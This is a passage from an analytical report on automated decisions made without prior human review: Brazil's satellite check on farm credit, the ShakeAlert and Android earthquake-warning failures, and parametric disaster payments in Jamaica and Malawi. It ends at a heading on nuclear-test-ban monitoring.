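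The council skipped a regulatory impact analysis for both the original rule and the December 2025 amendment. The finance ministry cited urgency both times, although in 2024 the satellite check was still a year away. The agriculture and agrarian development ministries must now evaluate the results of the 2025 amendment within three years of its start, by January 2029. By then the check will have applied to the smallest farms for a year.

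### The challenge in the Supreme Court

On 15 April 2026 CNA asked the Supreme Court to suspend the first two resolutions. It argues that they presume guilt, restrict credit before the farmer can respond, and set no deadline for reviewing the farmer's explanation. It filed the request in ADPF 1,228, a 2025 case before Justice Gilmar Mendes that challenges a presidential decree. The council, the government's lawyers and the prosecutor general respond that the resolutions are separate from the decree and do not belong in the case.

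The request was still pending in early November. The postponement has removed most of its urgency, as Legal 500 notes, but for the largest farms the postponement lasts only until January. If the court accepts the procedural objection, CNA would presumably have to bring its arguments in a new case, and the court would not yet have ruled on whether a bank may require farmers to prove their innocence.

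CNA's most practical complaint is the lack of a deadline, which the council could fix without giving up the check. It could require banks to decide within, say, 30 days of receiving a complete set of documents, and to give written reasons for a refusal. It could also name an agency to settle disputes that banks are not competent to judge, such as whether a flood counts as clearing.

CNA wants to go much further. It reads the Forest Code as allowing credit restrictions only where there is an embargo. On that reading, a farm with recent illegal clearing could keep borrowing at subsidised rates until an environmental agency embargoed it. CNA helped draft Bill 205/2025 by Senator Jaime Bagattoli, who chaired the subcommittee on embargoes. The bill would tie environmental conditions on farm credit to those in the Code. A separate proposal in Congress, PDL 169/2026, would cancel the satellite check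 directly.

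## Earthquake warnings sent to phones without human review

Earthquake warnings must arrive before the shaking, so software sends them to phones without human review, and people examine its decisions afterwards. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, relies on seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as sensors and covers many countries that have no warning system of their own. In December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people about an earthquake that did not happen. Google's worst known failure was in Türkiye in 2023, when it sent its strongest warning to 469 phones instead of about ten million.

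### Why nobody can check a warning first

An earthquake begins when rock slips along a fault. The slip sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower S-waves, which shake the ground much harder. Nobody can predict the slip. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a scientist who works on Google's system, explains that early warning starts only once the slip has begun. Sensors detect the P-waves, and the signal sent to phones travels faster than the S-waves.

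S-waves cover about 3.5 km per second. If an alert reaches phones *T* seconds after the earthquake starts, someone *d* kilometres from the epicentre (the point on the surface above the first slip) gets roughly

*d*/3.5 − *T*

seconds of warning. The delay *T* includes the P-waves' journey to the sensors, the calculation and the delivery. The table shows what happens if an alert that takes 5 seconds has to wait another 10 for a reviewer.

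| Distance from epicentre | S-waves arrive after | Warning without review | Warning with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5.7 s | 0.7 s | None |
| 50 km | 14.3 s | 9.3 s | None |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 23.6 s | 13.6 s |
| 200 km | 57.1 s | 52.1 s | 42.1 s |

The review would expand the zone that gets no warning from about 18 km around the epicentre to about 53 km, and the worst shaking is usually close to the epicentre. The reviewer would also have little information beyond the few seconds of data that the software had already used.

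Real alerts often take longer than 5 seconds. On 9 December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. The first message went out 16.3 seconds later (ShakeAlert, 2024). By then the S-waves had travelled about 57 km, so Carson City had at most two seconds before they arrived.

### How ShakeAlert decides who gets a warning

ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations in its three states and also takes data from neighbouring states. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* names the two main algorithms, EPIC and FinDer. EPIC treats the earthquake as a single point and estimates its location and size from the first P-waves at several stations. FinDer compares the pattern of strong shaking with stored templates for fault ruptures of different lengths, which helps with large earthquakes. A third method, GFAST-PGD, measures how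 far the ground has moved. All three essentially use fixed formulas and templates rather than machine learning. USGS scientists examined how they performed in a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance during the Mw 7.0 offshore Cape* (2026).

The software then predicts how strong the shaking will be at each place, using the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, where 3 is weak, 4 is light and 5 is moderate. Intensity describes the shaking in one spot, while magnitude describes the size of the whole earthquake.

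Each delivery channel has its own thresholds for sending warnings. Wireless Emergency Alerts, a federal system that also carries missing-child alerts, sends them to areas with a predicted intensity of at least 4 if the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0. MyShake, an app from the University of California, Berkeley, sends them starting at magnitude 4.5, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. Android phones in the three states also relay ShakeAlert's warnings.

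Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* lists three levels of alert, all for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or above. "Be Aware" is for intensities 3 and 4 and makes no sound on a silenced phone. "Be Ready" is for intensity 4 in a significant earthquake and may override the phone's Do Not Disturb setting. "Take Action" is for intensity 5 and above. It overrides Do Not Disturb, turns on the screen and plays a loud sound.

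Machines can also act on ShakeAlert's messages. BART, the Bay Area's commuter railway, automatically slows its trains in response. Under the cost-loss rule, a railway that loses a few minutes by slowing down can act at a much lower probability than a factory that loses a day's output by shutting down.

### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m., ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City. It predicted moderate shaking there, light shaking in Reno and weak shaking in Sacramento (ShakeAlert, 2025). Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 290 km away, also received instructions to drop, cover and hold on. The threshold for Wireless Emergency Alerts should have excluded the Bay Area, so those warnings probably came through MyShake or the phones' operating systems.

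According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the data came from five seismometers near the state border. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres had malfunctioned. The fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. Scientists had described part of this failure to the New York Times a month earlier, in Graff's *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025). Christie Rowe of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory pointed to a faulty power system at one station, and Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that station had caused data transmission problems.

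ShakeAlert needs readings from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. This is a strong safeguard when stations fail independently. If each of four stations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading in any given minute, the chance that all four give one together is 1 in a trillion. But if a single communications fault produces three of the false readings, the chance of a fourth is 1 in 1,000 for every minute the fault lasts. On 4 December there were two false readings beyond the first three.

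Lux said the software should have discarded the bad data. In its statement, USGS says its safeguards "proved insufficient" but does not name them or say which one failed.

Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada were a false*, reports that the cancellation came several minutes after the alert, but FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen, alert canceled after thousands* reports a delay of about an hour. ShakeAlert's summary, which its software produced five minutes after the alert, still showed a magnitude of 5.9. Even the shorter delay was far too long to stop anyone taking cover, because the predicted shaking was due in Carson City within 7 seconds and in South Lake Tahoe within 15. Cancelling the alert could still stop emergency managers and news programmes from acting on it, though at least one television station had already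 reported the earthquake.

Berkeley's seismologists said the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, called this the first "through and through false alert". One false alert in 171 is a precision of 99.4%. With so few alerts, the long-run false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, but even that is easily low enough to justify sending alerts without human review.

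The count does not include missed earthquakes, however. According to the Congressional Research Service, a performance review recommended more sensors and better algorithms to reduce them. The count also treats an alert as real even if the alert goes to far too many people, which de Groot acknowledges has happened. People can also cause false alarms. In 2023, MyShake woke its users at 3:19 a.m. with a planned test sent seven hours early because someone had mixed up the time zones.

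### Questions from Congress

Five California members of Congress wrote to the director of USGS within a week of the false alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards ShakeAlert had, how USGS was working with state and local emergency managers, and what criteria determine whether the public gets an alert. In its January statement, USGS answered the question about the stations in detail, discussed the safeguards only in general terms, and did not address coordination with emergency managers or the alert criteria.

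Kevin Mullin, who led the letter, also called for proper federal funding and warned about "alert fatigue" in a press release (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the false alert to federal budget cuts and layoffs. The Interior Department, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was purely technical. These explanations could both be true, since poor maintenance can cause a technical fault, but USGS's account gives no evidence that cuts caused this one. In March 2026, Whitesides (2026), another California member of Congress, requested $32.6 million for ShakeAlert in the 2027 budget, citing the rising cost of operations and maintenance.

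The immediate remedy was to disconnect some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert while scientists investigated. But those stations help detect earthquakes that Californians will feel. In the real Nevada earthquake of December 2024, ShakeAlert's first magnitude estimate was correct and its location was only 5 km off. With fewer stations, the next warning from that area would probably be later or less accurate. By January 2026, USGS was still changing how the software recognises false readings, and said it had to do so without slowing the alerts.

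The false entries in the USGS earthquake catalogue in March 2026 were not ShakeAlert warnings. A catalogue entry records an earthquake that has supposedly already happened, and seismologists have time to correct it. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* quotes Yaareb Altaweel of the National Earthquake Information Center, who said he had seen the seismologist on duty correct exaggerated magnitudes and depths immediately.

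### An overestimate at Willits

In June 2026 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California. ShakeAlert's first estimate was too high, so the warning area stretched as far as Reno, roughly 300 km away, Rowe told KUNR (2026). More than 4 million people received a warning, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026). The alert counts as correct because the earthquake was real, although people in Reno probably felt little or nothing.

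A rough model shows how a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in area. Suppose intensity *I* depends on magnitude *M* and distance *R* like this, where *a* is a constant:

*I* = *a* + 1.5*M* − 3 log₁₀ *R*.

For a fixed threshold of *I*, the distance *R* is then proportional to 10^(*M*/2). If the software overestimates the magnitude by 0.5, the alert reaches 1.8 times as far and covers 3.2 times the area. The coefficients are only illustrative, but in any realistic version of the formula, a small overestimate of magnitude greatly enlarges the alert area.

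By that month, MyShake had sent 6.8 million alerts for 194 earthquakes. Counting the phones that received a warning but whose users felt no shaking would measure unnecessary alerts better than counting the earthquakes that turned out to be real.

### Phones as seismometers

Every Android phone has an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when someone turns the phone sideways. If a phone is lying still and its accelerometer detects what might be a P-wave, the phone sends Google a signal with its approximate location. A single phone is a poor seismometer, so Google's server combines the signals from many phones to decide whether there is an earthquake, where it is and how large it is.

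*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the Android system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. The system sent alerts for about 60 of them, some 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. Live Science reported that by March 2024 it had issued alerts for 1,279 events, three of them false. That is a precision of 99.8%, slightly better than ShakeAlert's.

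Two of the false alerts came from thunderstorms and one from an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate. In each case, as with the Nevada stations, a single cause had affected many sensors.

The *Science* paper also reports feedback from people who received an alert. Of these, 85% felt shaking, and only 36% got the alert before the shaking began, with 28% getting it during the shaking and 23% afterwards. Live Science misreported the first figure, writing that 85% of people who experienced an earthquake had received an alert. That would mean the system missed few people, which Google's survey can't show because only people who received an alert can answer it.

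People seem to tolerate unnecessary alerts. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 79% of survey respondents who felt nothing still found the alert very helpful. However, just over 1.5 million people answered the survey, out of 790 million alerts, and people annoyed by an alert may have ignored the survey or switched the alerts off.

In February 2025, phones in the Brazilian state of São Paulo sounded an alert at about 2 a.m. for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that had not happened. The Verge's *Google earthquake detection false alarm sao paulo brasil disabled* reports that Google disabled its alerts in Brazil. The state's civil defence agency had to explain that it had not sent the alert and had no record of an earthquake. Google's count of three false alerts covers an earlier period and does not include this one.

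### The Türkiye earthquakes of February 2023

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, and a second large one followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. Google's system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000.

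For the first earthquake, Google's system sent 469 loud Take Action alerts. About half a million people got the quieter Be Aware alert, which would not have sounded on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. Ten million people within 158 km of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Under the rough model for Willits, a magnitude estimate 2.9 too low would shrink the alert radius from 158 km to less than 6 km, which fits the small number of Take Action alerts. For the second earthquake, Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts.

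Google's software had stopped updating its estimate too early. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* explains that the software monitored an earthquake for only 10 seconds, whereas a magnitude 7.8 earthquake can take more than a minute to rupture its fault. Noisy phones that reacted late distorted the estimate further. Be Aware alerts also made phones vibrate, which interfered with the sensors Google needed. Google has since extended the monitoring to 30 seconds, become more selective about which phones it uses, and stopped Be Aware alerts from vibrating.

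Google then ran the new algorithm on data from the first earthquake. The magnitude estimate started at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and rose to 7.4 after 24 seconds, and the simulation produced 10 million Take Action and 67 million Be Aware alerts. S-waves travel about 84 km in 24 seconds, so people closer than that to the epicentre would have depended on the earlier, lower estimates. The simulation is also a weak test, because Google used the same earthquake to find the algorithm's flaws and to test the fix.

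Google told the BBC that every early warning system struggles with large earthquakes, and there is some evidence for this. *Setting Expectations for Earthquake Early Warning in a Large California Earthquake* (2023) reports that when researchers replayed the Türkiye earthquake through ShakeAlert's EPIC algorithm, it gave a first alert after 5.1 seconds but never estimated a magnitude above 6.4. That is still much closer to the actual 7.8 than Google's estimate of 4.9. Another phone-based system, the Earthquake Network, gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking during the real earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning in the M7.8 Türkiye*. The warning reached only people who had installed the app, but it shows that phone sensors could detect the danger.

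Having both a quiet and a loud alert made the effects of Google's underestimate worse. The underestimate shrank the warning area and also meant that many people received the quiet alert, which could not wake them. A single loud alert with a low threshold would have been safer in Türkiye, but it would also have woken many more people for minor shaking. The Be Ready level is a compromise, since it can break through Do Not Disturb for an intensity of 4.

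Two later earthquakes are better evidence than the simulation because Google could not adjust its software to them in advance. When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul in April 2025, the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and achieved 90% true positives and 99% precision, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts in the 2025 Marmara* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the system alerted more than 16 million people, while Google's July 2025 figure was more than 11 million alerts. But an earthquake of this size doesn't test the system for the fault that appeared in 2023.

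Venezuela's earthquakes of June 2026, at magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5, are a closer match. Google says its alerts reached 11.4 million people there (The Next Web, *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes*, 2026). In some videos people posted, the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. Those videos make it hard to doubt that many warnings worked, but they come from people who received one. The 11.4 million figure also doesn't separate loud alerts from quiet ones, which was the crucial difference in Türkiye.

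### Automatic checks in place of a reviewer

Software can use the time before shaking reaches distant places to check whether an earthquake is real. In the false Nevada alert, S-waves from a real earthquake would have taken about 83 seconds to reach the Bay Area. P-waves travel at about 6 km per second, so they would have reached stations 100 km from the supposed epicentre in 17 seconds. If those stations were working and recorded nothing, the software could have ruled out the earthquake.

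ShakeAlert could warn nearby places at once and wait about 20 seconds before warning places more than 150 km away. People at 150 km would still get more than 20 seconds of warning, and people in the Bay Area would get about a minute. Carson City would still have received the false alert. The pause would have given the software time to revise its estimate for Willits before it warned Reno.

This rule has weaknesses. Some regions have few stations, and the software must distinguish a station that recorded no shaking from one that has lost its connection. In the Nevada case, communications had failed in exactly the area the software would have needed to check. USGS may already use a similar rule among the safeguards it has not named.

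For large earthquakes, the software also has to keep measuring after the first alert so that it can widen the warning and replace a quiet alert with a loud one. Google does this by monitoring for 30 seconds instead of 10. An operator can add a warning later but can't take one back once people have acted on it, so it makes sense to start with a small area and expand quickly.

Cancellation is mostly useful far from the epicentre. A cancellation within a minute of the false alert would have reached the Bay Area before the predicted shaking. A fast cancellation is dangerous unless the software has very strong evidence that the alert was false, because it could lead people to stand up just before a real earthquake reaches them.

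People are still involved, but only between earthquakes. They decide how many sensors must agree, when a reading is too odd to trust, and how loud each alert is. They also find faults that the software missed. This review prevents the next mistake only if the operator looks for missed warnings as carefully as false ones.

### What the two operators disclosed

| | ShakeAlert, December 2025 | Android Earthquake Alerts, February 2023 |
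|---|---|---|
| Error | A warning without an earthquake | Far too few loud warnings |
| Early public position | USGS cancelled the alert and said there was no earthquake | Google said the system had "performed well" |
| Detailed public explanation | After 40 days | After about 29 months |
| Who pressed for answers | Members of Congress, the governor and reporters | Mainly reporters |

The BBC spent months after the Türkiye earthquakes looking for people who had received a Take Action alert before the first quake. It reported in 2023 that it had found none. Google's account of the failure, including the figure of 469, became widely known only with the *Science* paper in July 2025. Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was frustrated that this had taken so long, given how many people had died.

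Part of the difference is that a false warning is easier to notice than a missing one. Everyone who received ShakeAlert's false warning could soon tell that nothing had happened. People in Türkiye who got no loud alert could not tell whether the system had failed, their phone was offline, or they had been too close to the earthquake for any warning. Google had the data to answer this, but outsiders had to ask survivors one by one.

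But USGS also has to answer to more people. Congress funds ShakeAlert and can demand explanations or change the budget. California distributes the warnings through MyShake, and after the false alert the state pointed out that USGS operates the system (Phan, 2025, *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada after NorCal residents receive*). ShakeAlert also publishes a summary of each alert, often within minutes, though with a disclaimer of liability. None of this forces USGS to give a complete explanation, as its silence about its failed safeguards shows.

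Google chose when to publish its paper, and had to satisfy the journal's reviewers rather than a public body. The paper was candid and gave exact counts that embarrassed the company. But TechSpot notes that proprietary algorithms and the privacy of users' data limit outside scrutiny. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed in Myanmar's 2025 earthquake, but had received no reply by the time it published.

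Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems, but Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that some governments may decide they don't need their own because Google already provides one. His concern matters more as the service grows. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter about telling you to take* (Kerns, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the service covered more than 200 countries and regions, up from 98, and had sent over a billion alerts.

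Google could do much of what ShakeAlert does without revealing its code or anyone's location. After each large earthquake, it could publish the time of every magnitude estimate, the number of phones that received each type of alert, and an estimate of how many should have received the loud alert. A government deciding whether to build its own network could then see how well Google's had worked in its country.

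## Disaster payments released by a forecast or a measured storm

Many disaster payment schemes remove human judgement on purpose. The parties agree in advance on an index, such as a storm's air pressure, and on the value that triggers a payment. A payment could easily wait a few days for a reviewer, unlike an earthquake warning, which goes out unreviewed because there is no time to check it.

Parametric insurance pays when a measured hazard crosses a preset value, regardless of the damage it caused. A catastrophe bond provides the same kind of cover with money from investors, who lose some or all of it if the hazard is severe enough. In anticipatory action, a humanitarian fund releases money based on a forecast, before the disaster arrives.

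All these schemes carry basis risk, the chance that the index does not match the actual loss. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 and the full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. The model used for Malawi's drought insurance calculated that no payment was due for a season in which 6.5 million people needed food aid, because it was set up for the wrong type of maize.

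### The pressure and location test

The World Bank first sold Jamaica's current kind of bond in 2021, then again in 2024 and 2026. Investors provide the principal, and Jamaica's premium pays for their extra interest. If a storm qualifies, the World Bank keeps part or all of the principal and pays that amount to Jamaica. Otherwise, investors get their principal back when the bond matures.

The test for payment is a fixed rule with no machine learning. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding sea, each with its own threshold for central pressure, the air pressure in the middle of a storm. Lower pressure usually means stronger wind. Jamaica gets a payment if a storm's track crosses a box while the storm's central pressure is at or below that box's threshold. Payments range from 30% of the principal to 100% for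 stronger storms, which on the 2024 bond meant $45 million to $150 million.

The US National Hurricane Center supplies the storm's track and pressure. AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm, compared these with the grid for the first two bonds. In 2021 Jamaica had to send AIR a notice to start the process, and the World Bank then paid based on AIR's report, without assessing the country's actual losses.

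AIR had very little discretion. The 2021 prospectus from IBRD (the World Bank's main lending arm), *Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes*, did not require AIR to check the Hurricane Center's figures. AIR's result was final unless someone reported a "manifest error" in writing within three business days of its publication. The prospectus also ruled out any separate review of the method or the data.

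Investors value this rigidity. Plenum Investments, a Zurich fund manager that bought the 2024 bond, told Fortune that a parametric trigger "minimizes uncertainty post event". If Jamaica could collect $150 million by declaring a catastrophe, it would have a strong reason to declare one, and investors would charge for that risk. A government also gains, because it does not have to wait for a damage survey or argue with an insurer over the amount.

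### Why Beryl paid nothing

Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in early July 2024, damaging homes and infrastructure along the coast and crops in several farming parishes. The government declared the whole island a disaster area. Plenum told investors that the storm had crossed six of the 19 boxes without reaching the required pressure in any of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024).

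Accounts differ on how narrowly Hurricane Beryl missed triggering the bond. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". An early analysis in the trade publication Artemis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, suggested a wider gap. According to that analysis, the storm crossed two boxes where the pressure had to fall to 950 and 940 millibars, but its pressure at closest approach was 959. The next box had a threshold of 960, so Beryl might have qualified on a slightly different track. Neither account is the official calculation.

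Because of the minimum payment, Jamaica receives $45 million if a storm's pressure is exactly at the threshold but nothing if it is one millibar higher. A small error in the measured pressure could therefore benefit either side by $45 million. A payment scale that started near zero would remove this jump, but payments for borderline storms would then be small.

Central pressure is also a narrow measure of a hurricane, since it leaves out rainfall. Jamaica has separate policies for cyclones and heavy rain with CCRIF, the Caribbean governments' shared insurance fund. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, reported that Beryl had triggered payouts from both, totaling about $26.6 million. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection judged that these payouts and the government's own reserves gave Jamaica enough money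 after Beryl, according to Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*.

### What Melissa paid

Melissa, the most powerful storm to strike Jamaica, made landfall in October 2025. Nine days later AIR confirmed that the full $150 million was due. The World Bank (2025) announced the result on 7 November, and Jamaica had the money by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). CCRIF paid another $70.8 million for the cyclone and $21.1 million for the rain (World Bank, *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane*, 2025), bringing the total to about $242 million.

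Ahmed and Rambarran warned after Hurricane Beryl that such bonds could become a "perverse transfer tool" that moved scarce public money to investors. They put Jamaica's premium at $10.5 million a year. The payment after Hurricane Melissa equals more than 14 years of premiums at that rate, so their criticism looks much weaker, although one storm doesn't show that the price is fair.

The terms of the 2026 bond allow a better test. It covers $200 million over four years, and the World Bank puts the chance of any payment at 3.86% a year. The chance of at least one payment in four years is then

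1 − (1 − 0.0386)⁴ ≈ 0.15.

Jamaica should therefore expect nothing from about 85% of bonds like this. The average payment is 2.48% of the principal a year, or about $5 million, while investors receive a risk margin of 6.75%, or $13.5 million, so Jamaica pays about 2.7 times what it can expect back. That can still be sensible for a country that would otherwise have to borrow heavily after a disaster, but the bond is an expensive way to pay for ordinary storms.

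George Richardson of the World Bank's treasury told Fortune that looser triggers would mean higher premiums. Suppose Jamaica loosened its trigger until payments were twice as likely, and every extra payment was the 30% minimum. The expected payout would rise by 3.86% × 30%, or about 1.2% of the principal ($2.3 million a year). If investors kept the same markup, the premium would rise by $6.3 million a year. For storms like Beryl, Jamaica would probably do better to put that money in its own reserve fund.

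### The wrong maize in Malawi

Malawi's drought policy for 2015-16 depended on a model of how many people the drought would affect, rather than on a direct measurement such as a storm's pressure. The insurer was ARC Ltd, a mutual company linked to African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether a chosen crop got enough water. It then uses fixed data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate the number of people affected and the cost of helping them.

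According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. If the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that the response would cost more than $58.58 million, ARC Ltd would pay a share of the cost above that amount, up to $30 million.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Malawi buys the policy |
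| April 2016 | The government declares a national emergency |
| May 2016 | The government, UN agencies and charities assess 6.5 million people as needing food aid, while the model shows 20,594 affected by drought |
| 14 November 2016 | ARC announces a payment of about $8.1 million under an amended policy |
| January 2017 | Malawi receives the money |

The government's much higher count prompted ARC to investigate. ARC first checked the rainfall, and the satellite data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. It then ran household surveys with Malawian experts, including researchers at the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources. The model was based on maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The timing of the rain that season was particularly bad for the faster maize. An official told The Nation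 that changing only the crop raised the estimate from about 20,000 people to two million (*Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*).

Malawi's government and ARC shared responsibility for the mistake. The government led the yearly process of fitting the model to the country, and ARC worked with it and sold insurance based on the result. ARC says it now takes extra steps to verify what governments enter. Malawi asked ARC to spend more on training the officials who fit the model.

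The correction also left a gap that ARC does not discuss. The original thresholds imply a cost of about $42 per person, or $84 million for two million people, which is about $26 million above the threshold. The payment of $8.1 million is just under a third of that excess. On the same terms, Malawi would have received the maximum of $30 million for 6.5 million people. The two counts measure different things, since the previous year's bad harvest had already emptied the grain reserves. Still, ARC's claim that the corrected model matched the drought's actual effect on food security gives the model too much credit.

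### On whose authority the result changed

According to African Risk Capacity (ARC), the members of ARC Ltd approved the amended policy unanimously. The members were the insured African governments and the company's two funders, the German development bank KfW and the UK's Department for International Development. ARC insists that the corrected model triggered the payment automatically, so it was neither negotiated nor a gift.

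This is only partly convincing. The model did produce the payment once the members had accepted the new crop. But the policy Malawi had bought, with the inputs it had agreed to, produced no payment, and the members chose to change it after the drought, using discretion in a scheme designed to have none. That was probably the right decision, since the mistake was real and outside researchers helped to find it. The members also owned the company making the payment, so they had some reason to be careful.

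The policy was meant to provide money quickly, and the correction came too late for that. Malawi waited about nine months from its emergency declaration, whereas Jamaica's result was confirmed nine days after landfall. Malawi's payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of responding to the drought. None of the officials and experts Reeves interviewed would renew the policy. He interviewed them before ARC reversed its decision, when they had most reason to be angry, but Malawi did drop its cover for the following season.

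Malawi later returned to ARC and bought four policies for different regions. An earlier drought contract, backed by the World Bank and the UK, had used a national average as its index, and Malawi never got a payment even though droughts occurred. If half the country gets 50% of its normal rain and the other half 120%, the average is 85%, and a trigger set at 80% pays nothing. ARC Ltd expected to pay more than $14.2 million under the four regional policies in June 2022, according to The Royal Gazette's *Malawi benefits from payout for African risks* (2022). Malawi received a further $11.2 million after a later El Niño drought, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*.

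### Paying on a forecast

Even when an ARC policy works correctly, it normally pays at the end of the season, after the crop has failed. ARC and the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, have therefore added anticipatory cover in Malawi and Zambia, according to Capacity4dev, the European Commission's development platform. Families can use the earlier payments to buy food before prices rise or to avoid selling their animals.

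The evidence for this cover still consists mostly of projections. *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* uses an economic model and interviews to set out the possible costs and benefits of the product, which ARC was still piloting. Measuring the effect would require comparing families who got money early with similar families who got it after the harvest.

Paying early also means sometimes paying for a disaster that doesn't happen, which insurance on a measured hazard largely avoids. Humanitarian agencies can limit the money lost to these false alarms by splitting a trigger into stages. Suppose a fund has $2 million to spend each time a river threatens to flood. If the forecast ten days ahead gives at least a 50% chance of a severe flood, the fund spends $0.2 million on registering families and other preparations. If the chance has risen to at least 70% five days ahead, the fund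 pays out the other $1.8 million in cash. The table shows ten occasions when the forecast meets the first threshold. All the figures are invented.

| After the second forecast | Severe flood | No severe flood |
|---|---|---|
| Fund pays the cash | 5 | 1 |
| Fund stands down | 1 | 3 |

If the fund paid everything at ten days, it would reach families before all six floods but spend $8 million on the four false alarms. With two stages, it spends $2.6 million on them, made up of $2 million on the one full payment and $0.6 million on the three when it stood down. But families get no cash before one of the six floods, and get it only five days before the other five.

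A false alarm does less harm here than in most of the other systems, because the cash still goes to poor families. The rule that the probability must exceed *F*/(*F* + *B*) therefore supports acting on fairly uncertain forecasts. The main harm comes later, if the fund has run out of money when a real flood arrives. Two false alarms in a row could empty a $4 million fund, so its threshold should depend partly on how quickly donors refill it.

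### Strict triggers and overrides

Michael Bennett, also of the World Bank's treasury, defended Jamaica's trigger by telling Fortune that "the parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print". He has a good point about Beryl. Jamaica had agreed to the grid, nobody has shown that the data were wrong, and the storm didn't meet the test. Paying out anyway would have given Jamaica cover it hadn't bought, and investors would have demanded a higher return on the next bond.

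Ahmed and Rambarran want a mixture of hard triggers, such as pressure, and soft ones, such as a declared state of emergency. They point out that the World Bank already combines the two in the Cat DDO, a line of credit that a country can draw on after a disaster. The Inter-American Development Bank does the same with an option that lets borrowers postpone repayments. Both are loans, however, so a government that declares an emergency too readily still has to repay the money and has less to gain from abusing the trigger than it would with insurance.

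A soft trigger on a bond would also be expensive. If Jamaica could claim $15 million after any officially declared hurricane disaster, and did so once every four years, the expected payout would be $3.75 million a year. With the markup on the 2026 bond, the premium would be about $10 million a year, nearly as much as Jamaica was paying for the whole $150 million of cover in 2024.

The case for an override is much stronger when an input is wrong, as in Malawi. Jamaica's 2021 contract allowed corrections, but only within three business days. That is long enough to fix an arithmetic error in a pressure calculation, but it would have been too short for the maize error, which took months of fieldwork to find. ARC Ltd's members could amend Malawi's policy, but a vote after the event leaves a country unsure whether it will get the same treatment next time.

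A drought policy could instead give either side a few months to challenge a factual input and name an outside expert to decide. The expert could correct the crop used in the calculation, but could not raise a payment because the drought turned out worse than the index showed. The clause would also have to cover overpayments. A government that receives too little will always ask for an investigation, but one that receives too much because of a wrong crop has no reason to report it, and every such mistake makes cover more expensive for the other members. A survey before the season of what farmers are growing would prevent both kinds of error without delaying payments.

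## Human analysts in the nuclear-test-ban monitoring network

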